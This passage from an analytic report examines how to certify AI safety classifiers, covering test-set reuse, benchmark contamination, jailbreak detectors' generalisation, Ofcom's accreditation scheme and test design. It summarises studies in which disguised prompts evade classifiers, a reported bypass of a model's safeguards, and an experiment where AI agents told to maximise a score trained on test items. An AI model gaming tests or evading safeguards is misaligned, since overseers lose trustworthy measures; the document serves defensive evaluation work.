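A few pass-or-fail verdicts without further detail therefore loosen the bound only slightly. One retry, which iBeta allows in its testing phase, would add less than half a point. After three verdicts, a laboratory could bring the bound back to 4.3 points by using about 1,560 items instead of 1,000. The formula is slightly too cautious for a developer who stops at the first pass. Such a developer has seen only fails before each new test, so four tests involve at most four possible classifiers, and the bound is 5.0 points instead of 5.4.

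More detailed feedback uses up the test set much faster. An exact count of misses among 1,000 items can take 1,001 values, so it can reveal about as much as ten pass-or-fail answers. After three such counts, the bound is 11 points. A separate miss rate for each category of harm would reveal even more.

Returning the failed prompts to the developer ruins the test set. Even identifying which 200 of the 1,000 items the classifier missed gives the developer as much information as about 717 pass-or-fail answers, and the bound is then 50 points, which is too loose to be useful. If the laboratory also supplies the text, the developer can train on those 200 prompts, as in the invented example.

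The bound depends on several assumptions. The items must be independent, which rewordings of the same request are not. The laboratory must decide in advance how many answers it will give. Those answers must also be the developer's only source of information about the items, so the bound does not apply if the test runs on the developer's own servers or if the items were online when the developer collected its training data.

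Vendors could also get around a limit on answers by using several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that when contestants hold more than one account, the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, even with the Ladder. A laboratory would face a similar problem if a developer entered the same classifier as five products.

The formula's most important assumption is that future attacks resemble the withheld set. The 5.4 points allow for chance and for information leaked through the verdicts, but not for attack methods invented later. In NIST's spoof test, a very large withheld set of printed photos and screens would have given a precise estimate for those attacks but no warning about the undisclosed type 4.

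### How much harm reuse does in practice

These results describe the worst case, and ordinary reuse usually does less damage. Blum and Hardt examined a real competition to predict the quality of photos, with 1,785 usable entries from 200 teams, and found little overfitting. When researchers collected new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026). Most of that loss occurred because the new images differed somewhat from the old ones, not because the old test sets had been reused.

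*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that tests with many possible answers are harder to overfit by reuse. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, whereas a test of harmful and harmless prompts has two, so reusing a test may cause more overfitting for safety classifiers than for image classifiers.

The experiments by Bertran and colleagues are the closest to the choice a certifier has to make. The researchers had AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus build models for eight machine learning tasks. In one condition, the agents learned only whether each new model beat their previous best. These agents did at least as well as agents that saw full numerical scores. On the five classification tasks, their results were within 1.9 points of those on a second set they never used.

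In another condition, the agents could read the test items and had instructions to maximise the test score by any means. They often trained on the items. At 38 of the 102 points where the score had improved, the result was more than 10% better on the test items than on the second set. Bertran and colleagues designed this condition to provoke overfitting, and for several tasks they used smaller test sets or deliberately wrong labels, so 38 in 102 is not a typical rate. But a developer whose sales depend on a certificate has a similar incentive to raise its score, and has the same opportunity to train on the test items if the laboratory returns the failed prompts.

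### Test items in the training data

Developers can also train on a benchmark by accident. Baszta is a safety classifier for Polish text whose developers assembled a large training set from many sources. When they checked the training set against the public benchmarks they planned to use, they found that it contained 899 of the 900 items in PL-Guard. Baszta's F1 score on PL-Guard was 0.997. F1 combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. On four other public benchmarks, Baszta scored between 0.56 and 0.67 after the developers removed any items that were also in the training data.

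Those four benchmarks define harm differently from PL-Guard, so memorising doesn't explain the whole gap. The false reassurance about disguised attacks is more striking. Baszta did just as well on a second version of PL-Guard, which alters the prompts to test whether disguises can fool a classifier. That would normally suggest a robust classifier, but 765 of those 900 prompts were also in the training data. To their credit, the developers excluded both results. *Baszta* (2026) describes the overlap as invisible until the developers explicitly audited their sources. The audit looked only for identical text, so it would have missed paraphrases.

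Contamination doesn't always change a score much. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that four of the benchmarks used for another safety classifier overlapped with its training data, counting partial as well as exact matches. Removing the overlapping items changed most F1 scores by no more than 0.017. So a buyer who learns that a benchmark was contaminated knows that the score is unreliable, but not how far off it is.

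Researchers can measure the effect of contamination most easily by causing it themselves. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes such an experiment with maths and science questions. Researchers trained one copy of a small language model on 15,000 ordinary examples, and another on 10,000 ordinary examples plus six entire benchmarks, repeated three times. The second copy averaged 53% on those benchmarks, compared with 42% for the first. Even with the answers in its training data, the second copy got nearly half of the questions wrong, so a developer's first attempt to train a model on a test may fall well short of the perfect memorising in the invented example.

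A collapse on new prompts isn't always evidence of memorising either. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from the company ProtectAI had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data and a score of 0 on 200 unseen prompts. GuardNet's developers attribute the drop to memorising. But ProtectAI built the detector to catch prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that an AI system processes. The 200 prompts came from a collection of mostly direct requests, both harmful and harmless, so the detector may have scored 0 because it was built for a different task.

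### Public benchmarks and newly written prompts

The most direct way to check for inflated scores is to compare them with scores on newly written prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable safety classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. The smallest drop was 6.5 points, for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B.

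These drops are misleading, because the two sets contain very different mixtures. Harmless prompts made up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A classifier that flagged nothing at all would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, an apparent drop of 31 points with no change in behaviour. Young's totals make it possible to work out roughly how many of the harmful prompts each classifier caught:

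| Classifier | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The ranges are there because Young doesn't report how each classifier did on the ten new harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard's drop remains very large. The 26-point drop for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B disappears, because that classifier caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. The two classifiers in the table that did best on public prompts dropped the most, as one would expect if their developers had trained them on similar material.

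Young acknowledges that this doesn't prove contamination. The new prompts may just be harder. Young also wrote them with an idea of which styles would succeed, and a request that looks like ordinary business is harder to judge than an openly harmful one. To separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty, an experimenter would need new prompts in the same style as the public ones.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a paper on a system of the same name, reports a smaller test of LlamaGuard-8B, an earlier classifier from Meta. LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts of a kind it had trained on. Each prompt was then rewritten with three known methods of disguise that had not been part of its training, and it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%. The harm requested was the same each time, so the drop must come from the disguise. With 100 prompts per method, the margin of error is up to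 ten points either way, which is small compared with these drops.

The largest of these comparisons, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), combined 18 existing public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a language model, much as the first stage of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ does, and measured them by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing, it fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points. For single datasets, accuracy fell by 1 to 25 points.

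No test prompt needed to be in the training data for this to happen. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could classify those prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the source of a prompt, and it did so with 96.6% accuracy. If a developer withholds a random tenth of its own data for testing, the score on that tenth will probably be too high for the same reason.

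All of these are fixed sets, and testers who can adapt their attacks to the product's responses find failures that any fixed set misses.

### The case for broad training

Developers can reasonably reply that attacks have a lot in common, so a classifier trained on enough of them may learn to recognise harmful requests in general, including those in disguises absent from its training data. In the invented example, *g* would then be close to 100%, and a developer who trained on every known attack would be doing what customers need.

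In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues trained a small language model to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. It missed 1.7% of jailbreaks of the types it had trained on. They then left one type at a time out of training and tested the detector on it. For the five types with enough examples, the detector missed 0%, 0%, 4%, 4% and 8%. Three of the five were closely related, so the detector had usually seen something similar. It missed the most on the type least like the others.

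Detectors with a narrower task can do even better. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract an AI system's hidden instructions. When each of four families of attack was left out of training in turn, the detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average and raised no false alarms. All four families have the same goal, though, which is probably easier to recognise than the many kinds of harm that a general safety classifier has to cover.

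*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports the most favourable result, for a defence that works inside the language model rather than as a separate classifier. A version trained on three families of attack rejected 96.6% of attacks on average, and a version trained only on undisguised harmful requests rejected 96.4%. The two also refused harmless prompts about equally often. If the paper is right, a model that already understands disguised requests may need very little training on disguises, and newer safety classifiers built on stronger language models might benefit in the same way.

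A detector generalises more easily to unseen attacks from today than to attacks from next year. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023 and sorted them by date. They trained a detector on the first month and did not update it. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining it every week on new prompts, with its own verdicts as labels, cut the miss rate over the whole period from 4% to 0.3% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

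That is a strong argument for frequent retraining, and against any certificate that would discourage it. Retraining worked because jailbreaks changed gradually, so each week's resembled the last. Piet and colleagues found that the method fails on completely new kinds of attack. They also assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector. That was reasonable for prompts that people shared on public websites in 2023, but it is a poor assumption for a well-known commercial product.

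Broad training can generalise to new attacks, but the amount varies from almost nothing to almost everything, so a developer who relies on it should measure it by running the old and new versions of a classifier on the same fresh attacks. If the old version misses 200 of 1,000 and the new one misses 100, retraining has fixed about half of the misses on new attacks. For the result to be convincing, someone other than the developer should choose the attacks, from sources that neither version trained on. Both versions should have the same false alarm rate, and the results should list each family of attack separately, as spoof tests do for each species of spoof.

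None of these studies runs this comparison on a commercial classifier before and after it trains on a published benchmark. The comparison would not be difficult to run with Llama Guard 4, which anyone can download. A tester could train a copy on a public benchmark until the copy misses nothing in it, then test both versions on a few hundred new prompts.

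## Existing tests and accreditation schemes for content classifiers

Britain's legal scheme for approving content classifiers is probably the closest existing counterpart to the certification of spoof detectors. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the communications regulator Ofcom can order an online service to use an "accredited" tool to detect terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse content. Accreditation here means official approval of the tool, not recognition of a laboratory. Ofcom first proposed both auditing the developer's evidence and testing the tool independently, but in May 2026 it advised the government to rely on the audit alone.

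These tools mostly check what people post or send to each other, whereas AI safety classifiers check what people ask an AI system and what it answers, but people try to evade both. Ofcom also had to settle questions that any certifier of safety classifiers would face, such as who runs the tests, what data they use and who pays.

### What Ofcom can order

Section 121 of the Act applies to search engines and to services where users share content, such as social media and messaging apps. Ofcom can order a content-sharing service to find and take down terrorism content, or keep users from encountering it, but only where people share it publicly. For CSEA content, the power extends to private messages. The service may use the tool alone or with human moderators. Ofcom can also order a service to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find a CSEA tool that meets the standards.

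Before issuing such an order, called a Technology Notice, Ofcom must obtain a report from a skilled person, warn the service and give it time to respond. It must also consider how common the content is on the service, how the tool would affect privacy and lawful expression, and whether a less intrusive measure would work. A notice to use an accredited tool can impose requirements for up to 36 months. Before the notice ends, Ofcom must normally review how far the service has used the tool and how well it has worked.

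Under section 125, a tool counts as accredited if Ofcom, or someone Ofcom appoints, has approved it as meeting "minimum standards of accuracy". The Secretary of State approves and publishes those standards after taking Ofcom's advice. The section does not require the accreditor to run the tool, so the standards determine whether approval involves a test or only a review of documents.

Ofcom's accreditation has a narrower purpose than a FIDO certificate. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, suggested making accreditation a publicly recognised quality mark. Ofcom rejected the idea in an annex to *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), saying that accreditation means only that it could require a tool in a notice, not that it endorses the tool.

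Developers may well advertise their accreditation. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), written by the consultancy PUBLIC, reports that applying is voluntary and that potential applicants said their willingness depended on commercial benefits such as credibility and access to customers. A customer who sees "accredited by Ofcom" in a brochure will probably assume that Ofcom has tested the tool.

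### Why Ofcom dropped independent testing

When Ofcom consulted on the standards in December 2024, it proposed auditing every tool, then independently testing the performance of those that passed. Ofcom or an outside assessor would have run all tools in the same category on the same dataset. This resembles NIST's test of face PAD algorithms, and one respondent recommended NIST's face evaluations to Ofcom as a model, praising their quick results.

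Ofcom's advice of May 2026 left out the second stage. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) summarised the reasons as legal, technical and financial, and said the decision applied "for now". In its response to the consultation, Ofcom mentioned the cost to itself and to developers, and the risk that a more complex process would deter applicants.

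That risk matters because Ofcom can't order a service to use an accredited tool if there aren't any. Ofcom therefore tried to set the standards no higher than necessary, partly by not requiring independent testing. It also accepted that if no tool met even these standards, the reason would probably be that no applicant's tool was accurate enough.

The legal difficulty is that a tester needs real examples of the content, and few organisations are legally allowed to handle CSEA material. The feasibility study concluded that a test would require formal agreements with authorised holders of the data and a tightly controlled environment. Its interviewees preferred storing the material on the tester's premises rather than in the cloud, and some wanted it kept within the UK. Testers of AI safety classifiers would mostly avoid this problem, because possessing harmful prompts is generally legal. Some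 prompts and answers, such as those about biological weapons, would still need careful handling.

Ofcom's own reasoning also provides a good argument for independent testing. Several respondents wanted developers to test on common data. Britain's National Crime Agency thought that testing every tool on the same datasets, including real abuse images, could build trust. The software company Videntifier suggested a standard test database for some tools. Ofcom replied that even if it prescribed the data, it could not easily tell whether developers had run the tests honestly or had used extra processing that artificially improved the results.

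That is a sound objection to giving every developer the same test and asking for the score, but it applies equally to the tests developers now choose themselves. With a common dataset, Ofcom could at least compare the reported scores. FIDO avoids the problem by not accepting a vendor's own results from spoof tests.

Before issuing a notice, Ofcom will consider whether to have an independent party test how well an accredited tool suits the particular service. This is sensible, because a tool that works on public photos may do badly on short private messages. But the test is optional and comes after accreditation, so a tool could stay on the accredited list for years without anyone but its developer having measured its accuracy.

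### How the audit works

The government published the final standards on September 4, 2026, as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). The scoring described here comes from the draft Ofcom submitted in May, which the Secretary of State was free to change.

The draft has four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. They contain 16 objectives, and the accreditor asks questions about each. For every question, the developer submits evidence and gets 5 points if it is "robust and comprehensive", 1 point if it has notable limitations, and none if it is inadequate, missing or apparently misleading. The score for an objective or a principle is:

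score = 100 × points earned / (5 × number of questions)

| What the accreditor scores | Minimum score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Performance metrics, the first objective | 80 |
| Each of the other 15 objectives | 40 |
| Each of the four principles | 60 |
| Overall | 60 |

If a share *f* of the answers earns the full 5 points and the rest earn 1, the score is 20 + 80*f*. A developer then needs full marks on a quarter of the questions to reach 40, half to reach 60 and three quarters to reach 80.

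The overall score is an average of the principle scores, weighted 30%, 30%, 30% and 10%. Each principle must already score at least 60, so the average can't be lower than 60, and the requirement for the overall score never changes the result.

Although they are called standards of accuracy, the draft standards set no limit on the rate of misses or false alarms, whereas FIDO's pass marks are limits on error rates. The 80 for performance metrics is a grade for the developer's evidence, not the percentage of content the tool catches. The results must show that the tool can detect the content, and the developer must have used them to decide that the tool suits its intended setting.

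Ofcom's reason is that the same standards have to cover very different tools, from image matchers to text classifiers, and it doesn't know at accreditation where a service will use them. One limit might be too strict for a tool whose results moderators check and too lenient for one that deletes content automatically. But separate limits for each type of tool and use would solve this, much as FIDO has separate limits for different certificates.

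### Which error the audit stresses

The only metric developers must report is the false positive rate, or false alarm rate. Ofcom's illustrative questions mention the miss rate only as one of several other relevant metrics. Spoof testing, as in iBeta's letters, emphasizes the miss rate instead.

The different emphasis fits the law's purpose. Ofcom describes accreditation as a safeguard for users' rights, meant to reduce the risk that a tool wrongly flags legal content. This risk is large when nearly all the content a tool checks is legal. Suppose a service checks 10 million images, of which 100 are illegal, with a tool that catches 90% of illegal images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would flag 90 illegal images and about 10,000 legal ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

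A test of such a tool needs many harmless items. By the rule of three, a tester would need 30,000 of them with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.01%. Ofcom recognised that its dataset might need more harmless items than harmful ones, but didn't commit to a fixed ratio. An AI safety classifier on a popular chatbot also handles mostly harmless requests.

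### How a tool could pass on limited evidence

The passing score for most objectives is easy to reach. If an objective has four questions and the developer's answers earn 5, 1, 1 and 1, the tool passes with 8 out of 20, or 40%, even though three of the four answers had notable limitations.

The objective on threats, the one most relevant to attackers, requires that the tool can respond effectively to a wide range of adversarial attacks, meaning inputs that someone has altered to deceive it. Ofcom's illustrative version has three questions, and only the third asks for evidence from simulated attacks. A developer could score 0 on that question and still pass the objective, with 5 for good evidence on reducing errors and 1 for limited evidence on adapting to new threats. The total would be 6 out of 15, again exactly 40%.

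The requirement for the whole principle offers only a little protection. Suppose robustness has 20 questions, so each point adds one to the score. The tool has 6 points from the three questions on threats and needs 54 from the other 17. Full marks on ten of those and 1 point on each of the remaining seven would give it 57, for a total of 63. Good evidence about backups, cybersecurity and busy networks would then make up for weak evidence about attackers, provided each of those objectives also reached 40. Spoof testers avoid this problem by giving each species of attack its own limit.

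The first objective is stricter. Ofcom's illustrative version has five questions, and a developer needs full marks on at least four to reach 80 but could score zero on the other. If the final questions and scoring were the same, that zero could be on the question about overall performance, which includes the mandatory false positive rate. An accreditor would presumably refuse to approve a tool without that figure, but the scoring formula alone doesn't require it.

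Some of Ofcom's criteria are demanding. For full marks on overall performance, an independent party must have verified the tool's results on large and varied test data. On a question about difficult cases, a tool scores 5 points if its results are consistent on material unlike its training data and 1 point if its performance drops significantly. On another question, a study of the tool's performance earns 1 point if it lasted less than six months, while the preferred evidence covers more than a year. A developer who worked to meet these criteria would have a much better-tested tool than most.

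The audit could therefore create a market for outside tests without requiring them. The question about overall performance doesn't specify who counts as independent. A test by an accredited laboratory would be good evidence, much stronger than a report from a consultant the developer had worked with for years. An accreditor that gave both full marks would remove any reason to pay for the better test.

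Developers without access to their own training or test data can have some questions removed. This happens with CSEA tools, because the developer may have to send its software to an authorised organisation and never see the images. Such a developer must first look for other evidence and convince the accreditor that none exists. The exemption is reasonable, but it can cover two of the three fairness objectives. If both were exempted, the fairness score would depend entirely on whether people can understand the tool's decisions, with no evidence about bias.

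### Test data that developers may have used already

An annex to Ofcom's 2024 consultation covered how to choose, source, check and update the data for an independent test that Ofcom later dropped. It also included measures to reduce the risk that developers had already used the test data to build or test their tools.

The law helps keep the test images secret. Since most developers are not allowed to hold CSEA images, a tester could hardly publish them, and a leak would be a crime as well as a breach of the rules. But few organisations are authorised to hold such images, so a developer might train its tool through the same organisation that supplies the tester, and some test images could then also be in the training data. The developer might be unable to check for this because it would have seen neither set. The tester would need the data holder to compare the two sets for near-copies as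 well as exact matches.

How much a developer learns during the test depends on where the tool runs. The feasibility study for Ofcom described three options: outsourcing the test to a third party, giving developers remote access, or running everything in a managed environment. The managed environment gives the tester the most control and is probably necessary for CSEA material. The study considered more flexible arrangements for terrorism content and harmless material. But harmless items also need protection, because a developer who knew which ones were in the test could train the tool not to flag them and report a very low false alarm rate.

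Some tools don't need to be tested on unseen data. Hash matching, a common method for finding known abuse images, computes a short code from each file and compares it with the codes of known illegal files. A tester should check that a hash matcher finds the files in its database, including slightly altered copies, and doesn't match harmless ones. A classifier meant to recognise new images has to be tested on new images. Ofcom's principles apply to both kinds of tool, but a developer's score on familiar files would be good evidence only for a hash matcher.

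Without a common test, the audit has to deal with this through documents. Developers must show that their datasets are varied enough to test how the tool handles data "not seen during development", where relevant, but they don't have to use particular datasets. An accreditor could still ask how a developer checked for overlap between training and test data, which would have caught a case like Baszta, the Polish classifier whose training data contained nearly all of a benchmark.

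### Costs and applicants

The feasibility study estimated what the scheme would cost with and without independent testing:

| | With independent testing | Audit only |
|---|---|---|
| First year | £1.2–9.3 million | £233,000–1.8 million |
| Each later year of accreditation | £340,000–1.1 million | £146,000–628,000 |

The ranges are wide because Ofcom hadn't decided how to run the scheme, and because the evidence was limited to 24 interviews, seven survey responses and a review of documents. The study projected 40 to 80 applicants per period and found that their number would have little effect on costs other than staffing.

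If the scheme ran for five years, with recurring costs in each year after the first, independent testing would add between £1.7 million and £9.4 million in total. That is roughly £22,000 per applicant at the lower cost with 80 applicants, and £235,000 at the higher cost with 40. The lower figure seems affordable for a tool that could scan private messages across a large platform. The higher one could deter small developers if they had to pay it themselves, though both figures are costs of running the scheme, not proposed fees.

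Much of the extra cost comes from secure premises and access to illegal data. Testing AI safety classifiers would rarely require either, but it would require skilled people to write attacks, so the estimate is a poor guide to what that testing would cost.

According to the study's estimates, the scheme would take 6 to 14 months to set up, and each accreditation would take another 4 to 9 months. If work started when the government published the standards, the first approvals would come between July 2027 and August 2028. Leaving out independent testing might shorten the timeline.

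### Who accredits, and for how long

As of May 2026, Ofcom hadn't decided whether to do the accrediting itself or appoint someone else. Google wanted any outside accreditor to prove that it neither develops detection tools nor has ties to companies that do. Google also worried that an accreditor would hold detailed information about how platforms catch offenders, which would be useful to people trying to avoid detection. The NCA pointed out that if Ofcom appointed several accreditors, it would have to make sure they all applied the standards consistently. FIDO has the same problem of keeping its laboratories consistent.

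Ofcom will approve specific products rather than types of technology. Cyacomb, which makes detection tools, had argued that the law might allow Ofcom to approve hash matching in general, so that each product wouldn't need its own accreditation. Ofcom replied that Parliament would have made such an intention clearer, and that approving a whole type could defeat the purpose of the standards. This seems right, since a product can implement a good method badly.

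The feasibility study discussed a proposed four-year accreditation cycle but questioned whether four years was suitable, given how quickly tools develop. It also suggested tying accreditation to one version of a tool. A significantly updated version would need a new accreditation before Ofcom could require it in a notice, while the old version would stay accredited until the four years were over. Ofcom postponed the decision on updates until it sets up the scheme, but its illustrative application form includes questions for developers about which version Ofcom accredited before and what has changed since.

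Tying approval to a version keeps the approval accurate, but it is awkward when people are actively trying to evade the classifier. The accredited version would fall behind new methods of evasion while the update that stopped them waited four to nine months for approval. The jailbreak detector of Piet and colleagues became much worse after nine months without updates. But if developers could update freely, the approval would soon refer to a version no longer in use.

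Another difficulty is that a notice could outlast the tool's accreditation. Ofcom could issue one near the end of the four-year accreditation period and impose requirements for another three years. Sections 121 to 129 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* do not specify what happens to a notice if accreditation lapses in the meantime. Ofcom can vary or revoke a notice at any time, but it could respond to a decline in the tool's accuracy only if it knew about it.

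The Act provides for more openness than FIDO's rules in one respect. Ofcom must publish a yearly report on technology that meets the standards or is being developed to meet them. If those reports name the tools, an outsider could notice one that stays in development year after year without being approved, which isn't possible with products that fail at FIDO.

### AILuminate and NSS Labs

MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for benchmarks of computing speed, takes an approach closer to spoof testing. Its AILuminate benchmark, launched in December 2024, has two sets of about 12,000 prompts each, covering twelve categories of harm. Developers can practise on one set, while MLCommons keeps the other hidden for the official test. Automated evaluators judge the answers, and the system receives one of five grades, from poor to excellent. Developers know what kinds of prompts to expect without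 seeing the official ones, much as FIDO vendors have the recipes for making the fakes used in testing without having the fakes themselves.

AILuminate tests a complete AI system rather than a classifier. If a chatbot with a classifier gets a good grade, the classifier may have blocked the harmful prompts, or the underlying model may have refused them anyway. The grade is useful to someone choosing a chatbot, but it doesn't measure the classifier's miss rate. It depends on the share of unsafe answers, so a system that refused every request would do very well. A certifier of classifiers would have to add harmless prompts and count the false alarms.

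A developer that runs the system on its own servers can also see the hidden prompts. MLCommons can forbid the developer to keep them, but would find it hard to check whether the developer did.

In March 2026 NSS Labs, a company that tests security products, introduced a framework for testing AI guardrails, which include safety classifiers. It has industry backers, whose support can help a tester get access to products and agree on methods. But a backer that sells guardrails would have a stake in how hard the test is, as do the vendors that help edit FIDO's requirements. Before relying on a result, a buyer should find out whether the vendor paid for the test, whether it saw the attacks beforehand and whether it could have kept a failure private.

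### Accreditation for AI testing laboratories

In AI, accreditation bodies mainly recognise auditors of management systems. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its development and use of AI, and an accredited auditor can certify that a company meets them. The certificate covers procedures such as assessing risks and assigning responsibilities, so a company could get it with a classifier that misses a third of harmful prompts, as long as it managed that weakness properly. Much of Ofcom's audit also examines procedures rather than how well a classifier performs.

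ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for laboratories, isn't limited to physical products, so an accreditor such as NVLAP could in principle use it for tests of safety classifiers. Deciding what to put in the scope of accreditation is harder. A biometrics laboratory's scope can list ISO/IEC 30107-3, but safety classifiers don't seem to have a widely accepted equivalent. A laboratory can also seek accreditation for its own method, but then a buyer would have to read the method to know how demanding the test was, and two accredited laboratories could give the same classifier very different results.

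## A certification test designed for AI safety classifiers

A test standard for AI safety classifiers could reuse much of ISO/IEC 30107-3. Most parts of a spoof test have a counterpart in a classifier test, but few match exactly.

| Spoof test | Classifier test | Where the translation strains |
|---|---|---|
| Species: all fakes made by one method | Family: all prompts that use one attack technique | One prompt can combine several techniques |
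| Person copied | Harm topic, such as malware or fraud | Some topics are far more dangerous than others |
| Attack instrument, such as one mask | One prompt or scripted conversation | Sending the same prompt again usually adds no information |
| Check that the fake matches the person copied | Check that the prompt gets harmful help from the same model without the classifier | The model may refuse without any help from the classifier |
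| Real user | Harmless request | People disagree about what is harmless |

Role-play, coded language and requests spread over several messages could each be a family of attacks. But attackers combine these techniques, and software can automate the process. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI describes breaking jailbreaks down into building blocks, recombining them automatically and running several hundred thousand prompts. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs, so a scheme can't give every combination its own family. It could sort each prompt by its main technique and add one family for mixtures.

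Harm topics are a poorer match for the people copied in a spoof test, because those people's faces all matter about equally. A classifier that misses everything about biological weapons is much worse than one that misses everything about pirated films, so the laboratory should report results by topic as well as by family.

Testing with prompts gives better statistics than testing with masks, although it means writing more test items. FIDO's 150 attempts per species come from only 15 fakes, but a classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so 300 attempts require 300 different prompts. Classifiers that read the model's answers are an exception, because the answers vary from one try to the next.

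### Checking that an attack works

A laboratory that counts useless attacks as blocked will make a classifier look better than it is. The natural way to check a prompt is to send it to the same model with the classifier switched off and see whether the answer would help someone do harm. Cunningham et al. used a similar comparison when they tested Anthropic's classifiers. They counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria on a grading list as the answer from a model without safeguards.

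Checking the model's answer matters because disguising a prompt can confuse the model as well as the classifier. One method of disguise cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. A prompt that passes the classifier but gets a muddled answer is like a mask that passes a liveness check but doesn't match the victim's face.

Comparing results with and without the classifier also avoids crediting it with the model's own refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, sent 100 harmful requests as images to a model guarded by one of two classifiers. The system refused all 100 with a classifier that could read images and 91 with a text-only classifier. But the text-only classifier blocked none of the requests, so all 91 refusals came from the model. A buyer who used that classifier with a more compliant model would have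 had almost no protection.

A laboratory should therefore count the classifier's blocks separately, and the certificate should state which kinds of input it covers. Blocks are easy to count when a fixed message replaces the model's answer, but much harder to count when a safeguard works silently. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic decided to make one set of safeguards in its Claude Fable 5 model visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

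Test software can also distort the result. Zhang and colleagues found that a text classifier blocked 28 to 30 of 100 disguised requests, but 98 when the software gave it the plain request behind each disguise, which a classifier in real use would not receive. Four other published test programs had the same design flaw, so an accreditor should check what the laboratory's software sends to the classifier.

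The developer usually has to supply the unguarded model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that a version with limited safety training may help some assessments but calls for security guarantees from the assessor. A laboratory could use a similar open-weight model instead, though that model might be less capable. For the most dangerous topics, the check would produce dangerous instructions, so the laboratory would need secure premises or safer substitute questions.

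### Who decides what counts as harmful

Developers now mostly decide for themselves what their models' classifiers should block. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026, into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Dual-use requests can serve attackers or defenders. Anthropic wants its classifiers to block the first two categories and allow the last. They also block a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests as a "safety margin". Anthropic warns that the categories may change.

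The boundary can also move because of what other companies do. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find. Once one of those models can find them, the same request becomes acceptable. On Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, one that revealed the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious, but today it would rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A laboratory would therefore have to replace old prompts in its withheld set and also review the labels.

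Developers and outsiders can disagree about how serious the same output is. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concluded that the method gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The US government nevertheless imposed export controls on the model, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described the severity as contested. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, complains that developers in general listen to outside testers but dispute how serious their findings are.

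A developer shouldn't be able to relabel test prompts after seeing its classifier's errors. *GLiGuard* (2026) examined prompts labeled harmless that its classifier had flagged, and found that some asked about lethal methods or covert poisoning. It argued that the true false alarm rate was therefore lower than the benchmark score. The paper may be right about those prompts, but looking for labeling mistakes only among a classifier's errors can raise its score but never lower it.

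The scheme owner should publish a policy, and several people should label each prompt independently before any classifier is tested on it. The laboratory would score the prompts on which they agree and report results on the disputed ones separately, without a pass mark. The test should include the disputed prompts because labelers will disagree about many real attacks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

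If customers write their own policies, as with gpt-oss-safeguard, the laboratory can test the classifier only under the scheme's policy. A pass would show that the classifier can apply that policy, and a customer with a very different policy would need a separate test.

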